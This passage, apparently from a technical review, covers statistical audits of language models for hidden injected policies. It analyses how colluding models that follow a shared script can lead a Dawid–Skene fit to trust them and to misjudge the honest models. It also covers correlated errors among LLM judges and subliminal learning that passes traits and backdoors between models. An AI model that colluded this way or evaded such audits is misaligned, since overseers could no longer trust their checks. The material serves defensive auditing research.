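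Suppose an auditor asks 40 language models yes-or-no questions about one topic. The honest models are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The others collude by following a shared script, which matches the truth on half of the questions. The auditor fits a Dawid–Skene model with two classes of question. Those classes can naturally follow either the truth, which makes the colluders appear to answer at random, or the script, which makes the honest models appear to do so.

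The likelihood determines which version fits better. Compared with modeling a rater's answers as coin flips, a class that predicts them perfectly raises the log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69, per question. A class that matches 80% of them raises it by only 0.19. With 9 colluders and 31 honest models, the log-likelihood per question rises by 9 × 0.69 = 6.2 if the classes follow the script and by 31 × 0.19 = 6.0 if they follow the truth. The script therefore fits better, although fewer than a quarter of the models follow it.

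In general, with m colluders and h honest raters of accuracy a, the script fits better when

m · ln 2 > h · [ln 2 + a · ln a + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a)]

This is a close approximation as long as there are enough honest raters to make the true answer clear.

| Accuracy of honest models | Colluders (out of 40) at which the script fits better | Questions a majority vote still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 99% |
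| 80% | 9 | 99% |
| 70% | 5 | 97% |

The majority vote is much safer than the latent class model in all three cases. The latent class model gives the most weight to the most consistent raters, and colluders are the most consistent because they give prearranged answers.

The result depends on where EM starts. With 9 colluders, the majority vote is almost entirely correct, and EM would converge from it to the truth. Running EM from many random starts and keeping the best fit, which is usually good advice, could lead to the script instead. With 16 colluders, even the majority vote is wrong on about a third of the questions, and EM would converge from it to the script.

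If the classes followed the script, 31 of the 40 language models would appear in the fitted model to be answering at random, and the other nine would appear perfect. Real language models are unlikely to differ that much in ability, so an auditor might still notice that something was wrong. The auditor could then read the questions on which the nine agree with each other and disagree with most of the rest. But an auditor who looked only for raters with poor error matrices would investigate the 31 honest models and trust the nine colluders.

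Real carriers would be less extreme than these colluders. They would probably follow their policy imperfectly, and a policy might match the usual answer on more than half of the questions about its topic. Either would make the script fit less well. Still, high estimated reliability is not good evidence that a model is clean.

### When disagreement is not error

Nguyen and colleagues limit their benchmark to questions whose correct answers don't depend on human judgement. Many topics on which providers might inject policies have no such answers.

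Snow and colleagues included one subjective task, in which people rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed various emotions. Experts disagreed with each other on this task. For anger, one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' ratings at only 0.46 on average, while the averaged ratings of ten non-experts correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.68. Across the six emotions, it took an average of four non-experts to match one expert.

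Averaging worked well here, but this shows only that the average of many people's answers is a good predictor of what other people will say. Adjusting for each worker's bias improved the correlations by just 0.6% on average, since there is less carelessness to correct when people honestly see things differently. The measures aren't directly comparable, but this improvement looks small next to the gains of 3.4 and 4.0 points on the factual tasks.

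When raters belong to camps with opposing values, a Dawid–Skene model can badly misrepresent them. Suppose 40 raters form two camps of 25 and 15 that take opposite sides on every question, and each rater follows their own camp 90% of the time. A majority vote splits roughly 60 to 40, which at least shows that they disagree. The Dawid–Skene model estimates that the smaller camp is wrong 90% of the time, so it reverses that camp's answers and counts them in favour of the larger camp. It then reports the larger camp's position as the correct answer with near certainty.

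The estimated error matrices are still useful in that case because they separate the two camps perfectly, but it would be a mistake to read them as error rates. A strongly negative J on contested questions is a sign that a rater is following a different answer key. Versions of cultural consensus theory with several keys are designed to represent this.

### Language models as raters

Researchers now often use language models to judge the output of other models, and they combine several judges for the same reasons that they combine crowd workers. *AGORA*, from December 2026, compared eight ways of combining judges on three benchmarks of human-rated news summaries, conversational replies, and translations. It drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models. The scores below are average rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the panel ranked the items exactly as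 the humans did.

| Method | Summaries: 50 items / all 1,600 | Conversations: 50 / all 360 | Translations: 50 / all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| *AGORA* | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks. With all the items, it did better on all three, though by less than 0.02. It probably did worse with 50 items because it had too many unknowns to estimate. On a five-point scale, each judge's error matrix has 20 free entries, so five judges have 100, and 50 items provide only 250 ratings to estimate them.

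*AGORA* has far fewer unknowns because it treats the rating scale as ordered. It assumes that each item's quality lies on a continuous scale, and estimates how sharply each judge's ratings rise with quality and the quality levels at which each judge moves from one rating to the next. A judge who rates at random gets almost no weight. It gained 0.026 to 0.030 over Dawid–Skene with 50 items, and 0.001 to 0.012 with all the items.

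An auditor who records only whether a model answers or declines may not need the newer method. *AGORA* proves that the method's advantage, needing fewer items, disappears with only two categories and two classes. The advantage would matter for graded scores, such as a five-point scale of evasiveness.

The benchmarks measure labels, but one of the simpler methods also gives a hint about raters. It drops the judge that agrees least with the others and averages the remaining four. This raised the correlation on 50 summaries from 0.518 to 0.538, and it also beat the plain average on the other two benchmarks, at both sizes. So the judge that disagreed most was usually worth ignoring. That is reassuring for ordinary quality ratings, where nobody suspects most of the judges of sharing a policy. The paper warns that its results inherit any bias that all the judges share.

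Programs written by language models provide a more direct test of whether these methods can find bad raters. In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for ten simple programs that solve the same problem, and ran all ten on about 300 generated inputs. The programs are the raters and the inputs are the items. For each input, they recorded whether each program gave the most common output, and used a Dawid–Skene model to estimate each program's reliability. They trusted the highest-scoring program if its score was at least 0.95, and otherwise trusted none. Hidden tests then showed whether the trusted program was correct.

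They compared this with a voting score, the average share of programs that gave the same output, on 182 problems with programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | Trusted programs that were correct | Correct programs that it trusted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 86.5% | 68.8% | 76.6 |
| Voting | 87.2% | 59.7% | 70.8 |
| A language model judging the code | 94.2% | 44.6% | 60.5 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score. The Dawid–Skene model had the best F1 because it marked more of the correct programs as trusted. Voting had a slightly higher share of correct programs among those it marked as trusted, which matters more if a wrong accusation or a false clearance would do serious harm. The shared threshold of 0.95 also puts voting at a disadvantage, because a program can reach it only if nearly all ten programs agree on nearly every input. With a lower threshold, voting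 might have marked more of the correct programs as trusted, but with more mistakes.

Results also depended on the quality of the raters. Among programs with an estimated reliability of at least 0.95, 88.5% were correct when GPT-5.2 wrote them, but only 50.1% were correct when the much weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B did.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which the Dawid–Skene model succeeds and voting fails. A coupon is valid if the order totals at least 25 and includes at least three items. Three programs apply the rule correctly. Two others wrongly require a total above 25, and the last two wrongly require more than three items.

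| Order | Three correct programs | Two with the wrong total | Two with the wrong item count | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total 25, five items | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Total 40, three items | Valid | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| Total 25, three items | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The majority is wrong about the last order, but the Dawid–Skene model gives the three correct programs the highest reliability. As with the colluders, the model rates the largest consistent group highest. Each of the three groups is in the minority on exactly one order, so only their number distinguishes the correct programs. If three programs had the wrong total and only two were correct, the same calculation would rate the faulty ones highest.

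Programs written by the same language model may well share mistakes, so Dong and colleagues checked whether this made their method less accurate. They took 233 problems with at least one correct and one faulty program, and grouped the faulty programs whose wrong outputs were identical. They argue that if shared mistakes were a serious problem, the method would treat a faulty program as reliable more often when all the faulty programs fell into one group. It did so in 10.2% of those cases, about the same as the 10.0% when there were five or more groups. They conclude that the method is robust to the shared mistakes they observed.

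That comparison provides little evidence about large groups of raters with the same error. When all the faulty programs fell into one group, an average of only 1.9 of the ten candidates were faulty, compared with 7.8 when there were five or more groups. Both the number of faulty programs and the extent to which they share mistakes therefore vary, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test for an audit would fix the number of faulty programs at, say, four out of ten and vary how many of them share a mistake.

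## Shared errors among language models

Language models' errors are far from conditionally independent, even when different companies make the models. Results from audit tests that rely on language-model judges can also be conditionally dependent, and the models under audit may be related to one another.

### Wrong answers in common

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to count how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions,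 most of which have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models that err independently can still share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, which covered 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they used the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Some pairs still failed together, and in the same way, more often than these estimates predicted. These included pairs within Meta's Llama family and pairs among strong models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

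The standard latent class model does not correct for question difficulty. If some questions are hard for every language model, errors cluster on those questions, and conditional independence fails even if the language models have nothing else in common. The uncorrected figures are therefore the relevant ones for an auditor who uses language models as raters, though correcting for difficulty is a sensible way to look for hidden ties between them.

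More capable models share more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies whose errors are unrelated. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy.

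Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers, even after controlling for shared companies. On HELM, a pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

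σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

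m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding judges with the same average correlation would hardly help. Forty judges would be equivalent to 2.46 independent ones, and no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes. Kohli also calculated the effective number separately for each of the three correct answers and got between 1.85 and 2.40. Because this calculation holds the true class fixed, the result is direct evidence against conditional independence.

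The Dawid–Skene model was right on 70.7% of these sentence pairs, slightly less often than the majority vote. On a different task with only two possible answers, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

Choosing judges from different companies, rewording the prompt and retraining the model all did little to make judges more independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Rewording the prompt left it at about 2.2, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

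Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, reached similar conclusions using five small open models, each with two prompt styles, as ten judges that chose the better of two replies. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated than judges with different styles. Judges from the same model family were slightly less correlated than others on one dataset and more correlated on another. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

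Stronger judges were more accurate but less independent. The panels below differ in both task and membership, so comparisons between rows are rough.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
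| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation in the last row. Those three judges matched the key about 92% of the time. If the key were wrong on 4% of the questions and the judges were right on all of those, these mistakes alone would give a correlation of 0.48, even if the judges' real errors were independent. Mistakes in the key are unlikely to be the full explanation, because on a second dataset, where the same judges matched the key only 71% of the time, their correlation was 0.60. But that dataset asks which reply is safer, so the judges may share a standard that differs from the human labellers'.

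The effective number describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often a panel will be right, so a dependent panel can still do well on an easy task. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check facts about products. The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority matched the final labels 95% of the time. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers accepted 89% of the labels without review when the panel agreed with them. However, an expert who checked 400 of those labels found only 12 wrong.

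A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the answer key on up to 20% of the questions, chosen because one subgroup of judges had strongly supported the wrong reply. The average correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, even though its majority decisions became less reliable. A few carriers among many models would be such a subgroup, and the average over all pairs could easily hide them.

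### Two models that accept the same false claim

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked how much shared error an analyst can find without an answer key. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the claim was true and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict truth from the model's internal activations.

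Their main quantity is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

The overlap between models' errors is the sum of the overlap that independent errors would produce and the extra overlap from correlation. One study compared models from the same family with models from different families, using two types of probe that differ in how they find the direction in the activations that separates true claims from false ones.

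| Type of probe | Error correlation within / across families | False agreement within / across families |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 / 0.26 | 9.8% / 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 / 0.35 | 8.4% / 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement. Under the formula, if two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Differences in accuracy can easily cancel out a reduction this small. This happened for the logistic probes because two of the families each contributed only one model, and these less accurate models appeared only in cross-family pairs.

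Reading activations instead of replies didn't make the errors more independent. When the researchers adjusted the replies so that both methods accepted the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for replies and 9.1% for the difference-of-averages probes. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' better accuracy. The error correlation was 0.25 for replies and 0.28 for probes.

#### A lower bound without an answer key

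Gorbett and colleagues also showed how to prove that two models share errors without knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". The two claims can't both be true, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the models' rate of false agreement.

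The floor on false agreement misses consistent errors. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and both reject the opposite claim, their verdicts look just like correct ones. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims. In 6 pairs both models accept both claims, and in another 80 they accept the same claim and reject the other. False agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, depending on how many of those 80 shared verdicts are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone cannot narrow this range.

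The proportion of shared errors that the floor accounts for depends on how the models err. For the models' replies, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, largely because the models answered "yes" too readily. Adjusting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%.

An auditor could use the floor to show that a group of models shares errors on a factual topic before trusting their agreement. It would be a poor way to find carriers, because two models with a policy of denying an event would probably accept the denial and reject the opposite claim. Their shared error would be consistent, so the floor would miss it. The method also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which rules out many questions of judgement.

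#### The Dawid–Skene ceiling

False agreement also cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. Gorbett and colleagues estimated this limit by fitting the Dawid–Skene model to all their models' verdicts, without using the answer key. They then used the key to check whether the actual false agreement stayed below the limit.

| Dataset | Pairs of models whose false agreement exceeded the estimated ceiling, using replies |
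|---|---|
| Simple factual statements | 9 of 105 |
| Whether one passage implies another | 39 of 105 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 33 of 91 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 51 of 78 |

The ceiling failed for 132 of 379 pairs (35%). For each of these pairs, the Dawid–Skene model must have underestimated the error rate of at least one of the two language models, as expected when it treats shared errors as correct answers. The other 65% are weak evidence for the Dawid–Skene model, because a ceiling that is far too high would also hold.

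A classifier trained with an answer key could find many of the shared errors from the models' activations. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, but only 64% of the time on new datasets. Outsiders also can't see the activations of most commercial models.

### Why models share errors

A common base model is the best-supported cause of shared errors. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had extended to handle images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

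Public information doesn't always reveal such ties. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An auditor who sorted models by company would have counted these two as independent.

Common ancestry can't explain all the similarity, since models from different companies share errors too. Companies train on overlapping web text, so their models could plausibly learn the same misconceptions, but none of these studies tested this by varying only the training text. Kuai and colleagues name shared data, training on other models' outputs and similar fine-tuning as possible causes, and say they can't separate these causes with their analysis.

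The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to prefer better replies and found that the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But this experiment was brief and used about 200 examples, so it is weak evidence about the far longer training of commercial models.

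Question difficulty seems to explain little of the error that language models share. In Kohli's simulation, letting the judges' error rates vary with how much people disagreed about each item accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 14% with finer categories. However, human disagreement may be a poor measure of difficulty for language models, because a question that people find easy could still mislead every model.

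### Traits that pass through generated data

Training one model on another's answers can pass on whatever those answers contain. Arbabi and Kerschbaum planted their policy this way. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger route, known as subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt saying that it loves cats.
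2. Have the teacher respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those responses.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model often acquires the teacher's preference for cats, even though the training data contain only numbers. Filtering out mentions of cats therefore doesn't help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors, which are closer to a hidden policy than a favourite animal is, can also pass between models this way.

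The usual explanation is that teacher and student start from the same weights. The trait slightly changes the teacher's weights, and those changes affect everything it writes, including numbers. When the student learns to imitate the numbers, its weights change in a similar direction, so it picks up the trait too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are therefore required.

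Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small student models on numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal and compared them with control models trained on numbers from teachers without one. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

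| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they make the effect much stronger. The gap was smaller when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. In that setting, the trait passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

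*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all of a model's weights, though only in a very small model.

A trait can also persist through a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for owls and trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new copy on the previous copy's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every reply to questions about animals. The rate fell to 56% in the next generation and 21% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them. The researchers picked two of their three teachers because those two produced plenty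 of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

The tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the default system prompt, but measurements of their activations still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers. An audit that relied on replies could therefore miss an inherited trait by using different settings. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can also make related traits more likely in the student.

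Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to a policy of evading questions. But they make it plausible that one company's model could acquire a policy from another company's model by training on its output, without either company intending it. The second model could then give the same replies as the first, although its policy would not count as injected because nobody deliberately put it there.

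### Three kinds of dependence in an audit

The measurements above mostly concern models used as raters, which make the same errors on the same prompts. Dependence between the tests in an audit, or between the models being tested, can also affect the audit, and these two kinds of dependence have different effects.

If an auditor asks 40 models the same 500 prompts, the 20,000 replies contain much less information than 20,000 independent replies would. Adding prompts would not solve this, because the models would share errors on the new prompts too.

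Audit tests that look different may make the same errors because they rely on similar judge models. In the earlier example of 2,500 language models, tests A and B both wrongly flagged the same 70 clean models, compared with the 10 expected by chance. This overlap is equivalent to an error correlation of 0.46, between the 0.39 in Kohli's panel and the 0.56 for the three strong judges. The overlap that made the latent class model give wrong results is therefore realistic if judges' errors about whole models are as correlated as their errors about single items.

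Averaging a judge's scores over many replies removes its random errors but not its consistent biases. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. Two audit tests that use Qwen judges might therefore both be too lenient toward the same Qwen models that carry the hidden policy.

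**Dependence between subjects.** Suppose the 40 models under audit come from eight families of five. If the members of each family either all carry the policy or all lack it, the auditor has only eight independent observations of how common the policy is. If the correlation between members of the same family is 0.8, the same formula for the effective number gives 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 9.5.

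Estimates of the tests' error rates also become less certain when carriers are related. With four unrelated carriers, the standard error for a sensitivity of 0.80 is 0.20. If all four are versions of the same model and a test either catches them all or misses them all, the standard error is 0.40. A standard latent class model treats each subject's results as independent of the others', so it would report a standard error that is too small.

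### When the classes are families

A two-class latent class model may separate one family of language models from the rest, instead of separating the models that carry the hidden policy from those that don't. The measured correlations are large enough to suggest that this is a serious risk.

In the earlier example with models as raters, clean models declined 5% of 400 ordinary prompts, and an auditor could look for carriers by the extra refusals they shared. The table shows what happens to this clue if refusals are as correlated as the errors Gorbett and colleagues measured with their difference-of-averages probes.

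| Pair of models | Prompts that both decline |
|---|---|
| Two clean models with independent refusals | 1 |
| Two clean models from different families (correlation 0.26) | 6 |
| Two clean models from the same family (correlation 0.36) | 8 |
| Two carriers with otherwise independent refusals | 8 |

Two related models without the hidden policy overlap as much as two carriers do. If an audit of 40 language models included ten from one such family and four unrelated carriers, the family would contain 45 overlapping pairs and the carriers only six. A latent class model that sorted the 40 into two groups would probably separate out the family rather than the carriers.

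The same can happen when the subjects are language models. If one model family writes unusually short replies and the audit tests score short replies as evasive, that family could play the same role as the 125 cautious models in the earlier example.

Inheritance makes the two explanations harder to separate, because models that carry the policy may also belong to one family. But family membership is a poor guide to which models carry it. For example, a fit that grouped models by style might put both hosted copies of DeepSeek-R1 in the same class, although only DeepSeek's own copy stood out on China-related questions.

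### Questions without known answers

All of the error correlations above come from questions with an answer key, but hidden policies often concern questions without one. None of these studies measured whether models' refusals, omissions or slanted wording are as correlated as their factual errors, so extending the results to those questions is an inference.

Some evidence suggests that the dependence would be at least as strong on questions with no correct answer. Kohli's nine judges were less independent when people disagreed more. They were worth 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, compared with 2.18 on all 1,000 items. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett of creative tasks, which have no correct answers. It found that language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

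On political questions, models' answers may instead vary with their makers' region, as Buyl and colleagues found for political figures. Correlations could then be low between regions and high within them, and a two-class fit might just sort the models by region.

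## Ways to allow for dependence

An auditor who suspects that tests share errors can include that dependence in the latent class model, but each addition brings new unknowns. Four tests in one population provide 15 independent numbers, and the standard two-class model already has nine unknowns. The table counts the unknowns for the main alternatives.

| Addition to the model | Unknowns | Numbers left over |
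|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 9 | 6 |
| A covariance for one pair of tests in one class | 10 | 5 |
| A hidden trait in each class that affects every test equally | 11 | 4 |
| Two groups of subjects that every test gets right | 11 | 4 |
| A third class | 14 | 1 |
| A hidden trait in each class that affects each test differently | 17 | −2 |
| A covariance for every pair of tests in both classes | 21 | −6 |

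The last two have more unknowns than the data can determine. Adding a third class also fails, even though the data then supply one more number than the model has unknowns. Goodman gives this model as an example in which the unknowns still can't be determined.

### Covariances between pairs of tests

Vacek proposed the most direct remedy in 1985, which is to add a covariance for each pair of tests that might err together. If two tests have false-positive rates f₁ and f₂ and a covariance of c among clean models, the probability that both flag a clean model is

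f₁f₂ + c

If two tests have false positive rates f₁ and f₂ and their errors on clean models have covariance c, the probability that both flag a clean model is f₁f₂ + c. The probability that only the first flags it falls to f₁(1 − f₂) − c, so each test's own error rate stays the same. In the running example of 2,500 language models, tests A and B both wrongly flag some of the same cautious models. Their covariance is 0.03, so they both flag 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.03 = 3.5% of clean models.

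Accurate tests make few errors, which limits their covariance. A flags only 5% of clean models, so A and B can't both flag more than 5%, and the covariance c can't exceed 0.045. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, put the dependence on a scale where 1 means that two tests err on exactly the same subjects. For two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs, they calculated 0.33 among infected pigs and 0.49 among uninfected ones. For two tests for a parasitic worm in people, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17.

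If the auditor knew from another source that c was 0.03, seven unknowns would remain, and the three tests' results would give the true prevalence and error rates. Without that knowledge, there are eight unknowns, and the results provide only seven numbers to estimate them. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, note that classical methods need at least four tests to give a single answer when errors are dependent. They instead use Bayesian methods, which allow prior beliefs to supply the missing information.

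Schoneberg and colleagues tried to avoid priors. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the error rates with the covariances fixed and estimating the covariances with the error rates fixed. In simulations with 10,000 animals, it did better than a Bayesian analysis when both started from wrong error rates, and worse when both started from wrong dependencies. Alternating makes each step solvable but doesn't add information, so the starting values have to supply the information that a prior would, even though the method is meant for people who have no prior information.

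### A hidden trait that affects every test

Qu, Tan and Kutner took a different approach in 1996. They assumed that subjects in the same class differ in some hidden trait, such as the severity of a disease, that makes every test more or less likely to be positive. The probability that a test flags a carrier is then

Φ(β + σu)

where u is the carrier's value of the trait, which follows a standard normal distribution, β sets how readily the test flags carriers, and σ sets how much the trait matters. Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging over all carriers gives a sensitivity of Φ(β / √(1 + σ²)).

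In one simulation in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard set β to 2.31 and σ to 1.5, which gives each test a sensitivity of 0.90. Each test then flags an average carrier 99% of the time, but a carrier two standard deviations below average only 25% of the time. The tests therefore tend to miss the same well-hidden carriers, and audit tests could plausibly fail in the same way.

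Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used this kind of model to measure how much worse the estimates become when too little or too much dependence is assumed. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of four kinds of dependence and analysed each dataset in five ways. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, who took four similar blood tests and an unrelated culture test. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true values when the four blood tests shared a trait among infected people only.

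| Assumption in the analysis | Specificity of culture | Sensitivity of the blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is perfect | 0% | 89.1% |
| All errors are independent | 8.3% | 80.4% |
| Dependence among uninfected people only | 8.4% | 79.4% |
| Dependence among infected people only (the truth) | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Dependence in both groups | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Ignoring the dependence distorted the estimates most for culture, the only test whose errors were independent of the others', much as it made test C look worse in the running example. Allowing for dependence in the wrong class was no better than ignoring it.

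Allowing for too much dependence did less harm. When all the tests were independent, a model that allowed for dependence among infected people lost at most 2% in efficiency. Allowing for it among uninfected people as well made the estimates for culture much less precise, and between 3% and 13% of those fits failed to converge. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when an analyst is unsure that it exists.

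That advice suits their simulation better than it suits an audit. The tests had a typical sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 90%, so infected people produced most of the errors. If a policy is rare, most of the language models are clean, and shared false alarms could matter more than shared misses. The correct analysis also had exactly the same form as the process that generated the data, and no auditor can assume such a match.

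Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. All five tests were positive for 69 patients. A model with independent errors predicted 49 such patients, and one with dependence in both groups predicted 65. The choice of model had a large effect on the estimated error rates. For one blood test, the estimated specificity was 87% with independent errors and 76% with dependence in both groups.

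### Log-linear terms

A single hidden trait can't represent two unrelated pairs of dependent tests, such as two tests that react to caution and two that react to brevity. Log-linear models can. For each class, they give every pattern of results a score:

log(score) = Σⱼ λⱼyⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₗ λⱼₗyⱼyₗ

Here yⱼ is 1 if test j is positive and 0 otherwise. The term λⱼₗ is included only when tests j and l are both positive. Dividing each score by the total for the class turns the scores into probabilities, which are automatically between 0 and 1. Covariance models need extra constraints to keep probabilities in that range.

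The term λⱼₗ is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Among clean models in the running example, the odds that B flags a model are about 32 times as high if A has flagged it as if A has not, so the term for A and B is about 3.5. The sensitivities and specificities no longer correspond to single terms, so the analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the patterns in which a test is positive.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested these models on simulated data based on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, and on Keddie and colleagues' scenario in which tests share errors in both groups. They generated data for 500, 2,000 or 5,000 patients in three ways, only one of which was log-linear.

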